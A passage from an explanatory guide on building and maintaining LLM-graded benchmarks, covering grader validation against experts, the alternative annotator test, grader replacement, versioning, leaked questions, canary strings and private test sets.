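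*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) also sets a loose standard. Three senior physicians, who couldn't see the grader's verdicts, checked 159 responses covering 53 conditions. The grader could qualify if the 95% interval for its macro F1 included the physicians' average. A smaller sample gives a wider interval, so the grader can pass more easily with less evidence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote all 159 responses, so the check can't show whether the grader treats different models alike.

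OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, in 2026. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes it as 525 cases based on clinicians' queries, with a score that adjusts for response length. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.4 beat doctors who had unlimited time and web access. Validation figures for each model are especially important when a company publishes a benchmark on which its own model wins.

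### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a formal way to decide whether a grader can replace a human annotator. They recommend at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 items. The test works as follows:

1. Set aside one expert.
2. For each response, see whether the grader's label or that expert's label matches more of the remaining experts. If they match equally many, both get credit.
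3. Calculate the share of responses on which the grader got credit (ρ_grader) and the share on which the expert did (ρ_expert).
4. Test whether ρ_grader is significantly higher than ρ_expert − ε, where ε is an allowance for the grader's lower cost.
5. Repeat this for every expert, correcting for the number of tests. The grader passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose three pharmacists label 100 responses. When one is set aside, the grader is closer to the other two on 8 responses, that pharmacist is closer on 12, and they tie on 80. Counting ties for both gives a ρ_grader of 0.88 and a ρ_expert of 0.92. The grader easily passes with ε at 0.2, where the threshold is 0.72, but fails with ε at zero, where the threshold is 0.92.

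Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, because their time is expensive, and 0.1 for crowd workers, though they accept other values if researchers justify them. Specialised benchmarks, which rely on experts, would get the more lenient setting. That may suit a rough survey of thousands of documents, but it is hard to defend when a few percentage points decide a ranking.

The basic test also works badly when hallucinations are rare. If three experts flag the same 5 of 100 responses, a grader that marks every response as correct misses every hallucination but still passes the test, even with ε at 0.1. Similarly, a small Mistral model passed the test for consistency on SummEval because it very often gave the top score, which annotators gave 89% of the time. Calderon and colleagues propose weighting the rarer labels more heavily to deal with this.

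They also advise testing the grader on each field separately and reporting how many fields it passes. On images of skin lesions, for example, every model they tested passed on colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

No setting of ε can reveal an error that the experts share. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categories such as "hallucinated" and "not hallucinated", the ideal grader by their measure always gives the majority's label. Suppose 40 of 100 responses are hallucinated, and all three experts miss the same 20. A grader that copies their labels gets a perfect score, while one that catches all 40 disagrees with every expert on 20 responses and fails, even with ε at 0.2. The first-pass annotators in MDHJudgments missed most of the errors, so a test against their labels could easily have rejected the more accurate grader.

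Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the same limit in *AltRA-Test*, their newer version. Their test replaces one of three human labels on each item with the grader's and checks whether agreement drops by more than a small margin. Different experts can label different items, which is more practical for specialists with little time. With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations, and results depended more on the dataset than on the model. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, which would rule out MDHJudgments (alpha 0.15).

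They could compare the test's verdicts with known answers on only one set of simple images. Eight of the nine model and prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is encouraging, but the people were right 94% of the time on those images, so the result is weak evidence of how the test would perform on tasks where experts overlook most errors.

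### When a new grader changes the scores

Companies retire old models, so a benchmark's grader can become unavailable. *MeditronFO* (2026) replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemma-4-31B, an open model, as the grader for HealthBench. The two graders had similar macro F1 scores against physicians, 0.698 for Gemma and 0.709 for GPT-4.1. But Gemma's scores for gpt-oss-120b differed from those OpenAI had published. They were 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark, 11.6 higher on the hard subset and 6.4 lower on the subset that uses the general criteria.

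Running gpt-oss-120b again may explain part of the difference, but the difference is too large and uneven to ignore. No single adjustment would convert one grader's scores into the other's, and *MeditronFO* compares models only under the same grader.

FACTS Grounding also changed its graders between versions while keeping the same prompts. On the 320 human-rated responses, the first version's three graders would have passed 85.9% on average, and the two new graders 70.3%. The human raters passed 78.8%, so the old graders were too lenient and the new ones are too strict. A model's score could therefore fall by more than 15 points between versions even if its responses were no worse.

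The builder should therefore fix the exact grader model, prompt and settings for each version of the benchmark. An open-weight grader makes this easier because the builder can keep a copy. Any change to the grader, including a revised grading prompt like the one in SimpleQA Verified, calls for a new version number and another check against experts. The builder should also repeat the check when ranking a new generation of models, because their mistakes may be harder to spot.

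### Updating answers and rescoring models

A review may show that a gold answer no longer matches its source. If the builder made a mistake, they should correct the answer and rescore every model. If the world changed, the old answer is still correct for a question dated, say, January 2026, so the builder should keep it and add a new question with a new date. Overwriting the old answer would penalise earlier models for failing to predict the change.

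Rescoring takes little work if the builder has saved every response, along with the model version, date and settings. The grader can then apply the corrected answers to the saved responses, so the builder doesn't have to rerun the models, some of which may have been withdrawn. A simple numbering system uses 1.1 for corrected answers and 2.0 for new prompts, a new grader or a new definition of hallucination. Leaderboards shouldn't mix scores from different versions. Running several models on the old and new versions shows how much of a change in scores comes from the benchmark.

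A public form for error reports is also worth having, with a log of each complaint, the evidence and the decision. Developers have a strong reason to complain when a gold answer counts against their model, but little reason to complain when one wrongly counts in its favour. Corrections based on reports alone will tend to raise scores, so the builder should also recheck a random sample of answers that nobody has questioned.

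### Leaked questions and private sets

Published questions can leak into training data, as TruthfulQA's did. A model may then repeat a memorised answer, and its score will be a poor measure of how it handles similar questions. Labels for testing graders can leak in the same way. Calderon and colleagues warn that models may have seen popular sets such as SummEval during training, which could make them look like better graders than they are. A builder should therefore keep at least some of the expert labels private.

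A canary string is a long random code that the builder puts in every benchmark file. Developers can search for the code and remove those files from their training data. If a model can reproduce the code, it has probably trained on a file that contained it. A model that can't may still have trained on the questions, because someone may have copied them into a forum post without the code. Canary strings take almost no effort to add, but they work only when developers cooperate.

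Private questions give stronger protection. The FACTS benchmarks for images, factual recall and search each keep about half of their questions private, and Kaggle, a Google-owned data science platform, runs all the evaluations. *Halluscoring 2026* went further by having teams submit their hallucination detectors as programs, which the organisers ran on test sets that the teams never received.

Comparing public and private scores can also reveal a leak. FACTS Parametric has 1,052 questions in each of its public and private halves. For a model that gets about 60% right, chance alone would normally produce a gap of no more than about four points. If the model scores ten points higher on the public half, it has probably trained on those questions. The comparison works only if the builder splits the questions at random and publishes both scores, since an average hides the gap.

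Private questions don't stay completely secret when the ranked models run on their developers' servers, because every evaluation sends the questions to those companies. The benchmark's builder can ask the companies to agree not to store the questions or train on them. Withholding the gold answers also helps, but the developers' staff could still work them out. The private set will therefore need new questions from time to time.

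### Open release or secrecy

Publishing a whole benchmark lets outsiders find its mistakes. FutureHouse could audit Humanity's Last Exam, and the HLE-Verified team could repair it, because the questions and answers were public. Keeping a benchmark private also hides its wrong gold answers. A developer whose model fails a private question can't check whether the model or the benchmark was wrong, and neither can readers of the leaderboard.

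An openly released benchmark becomes less reliable over time, though, because each new generation of models has had another chance to train on the answers. Open release is therefore a good choice for a one-off study or a set for testing detectors, but a poor one for a leaderboard that should last several years.

For a leaderboard, it is probably best to publish a random half of the questions with their answers, evidence and anonymous expert labels, and keep the other half private. If an audit finds that 5% of the public gold answers are wrong, about 5% of the private ones are probably wrong too, because the same people wrote both. The builder can then look for the same faults in the private half and invite a few outside experts to check its answers under a confidentiality agreement. When new questions replace the private half, the builder can publish the old ones so that outsiders can check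 the scores based on them too.
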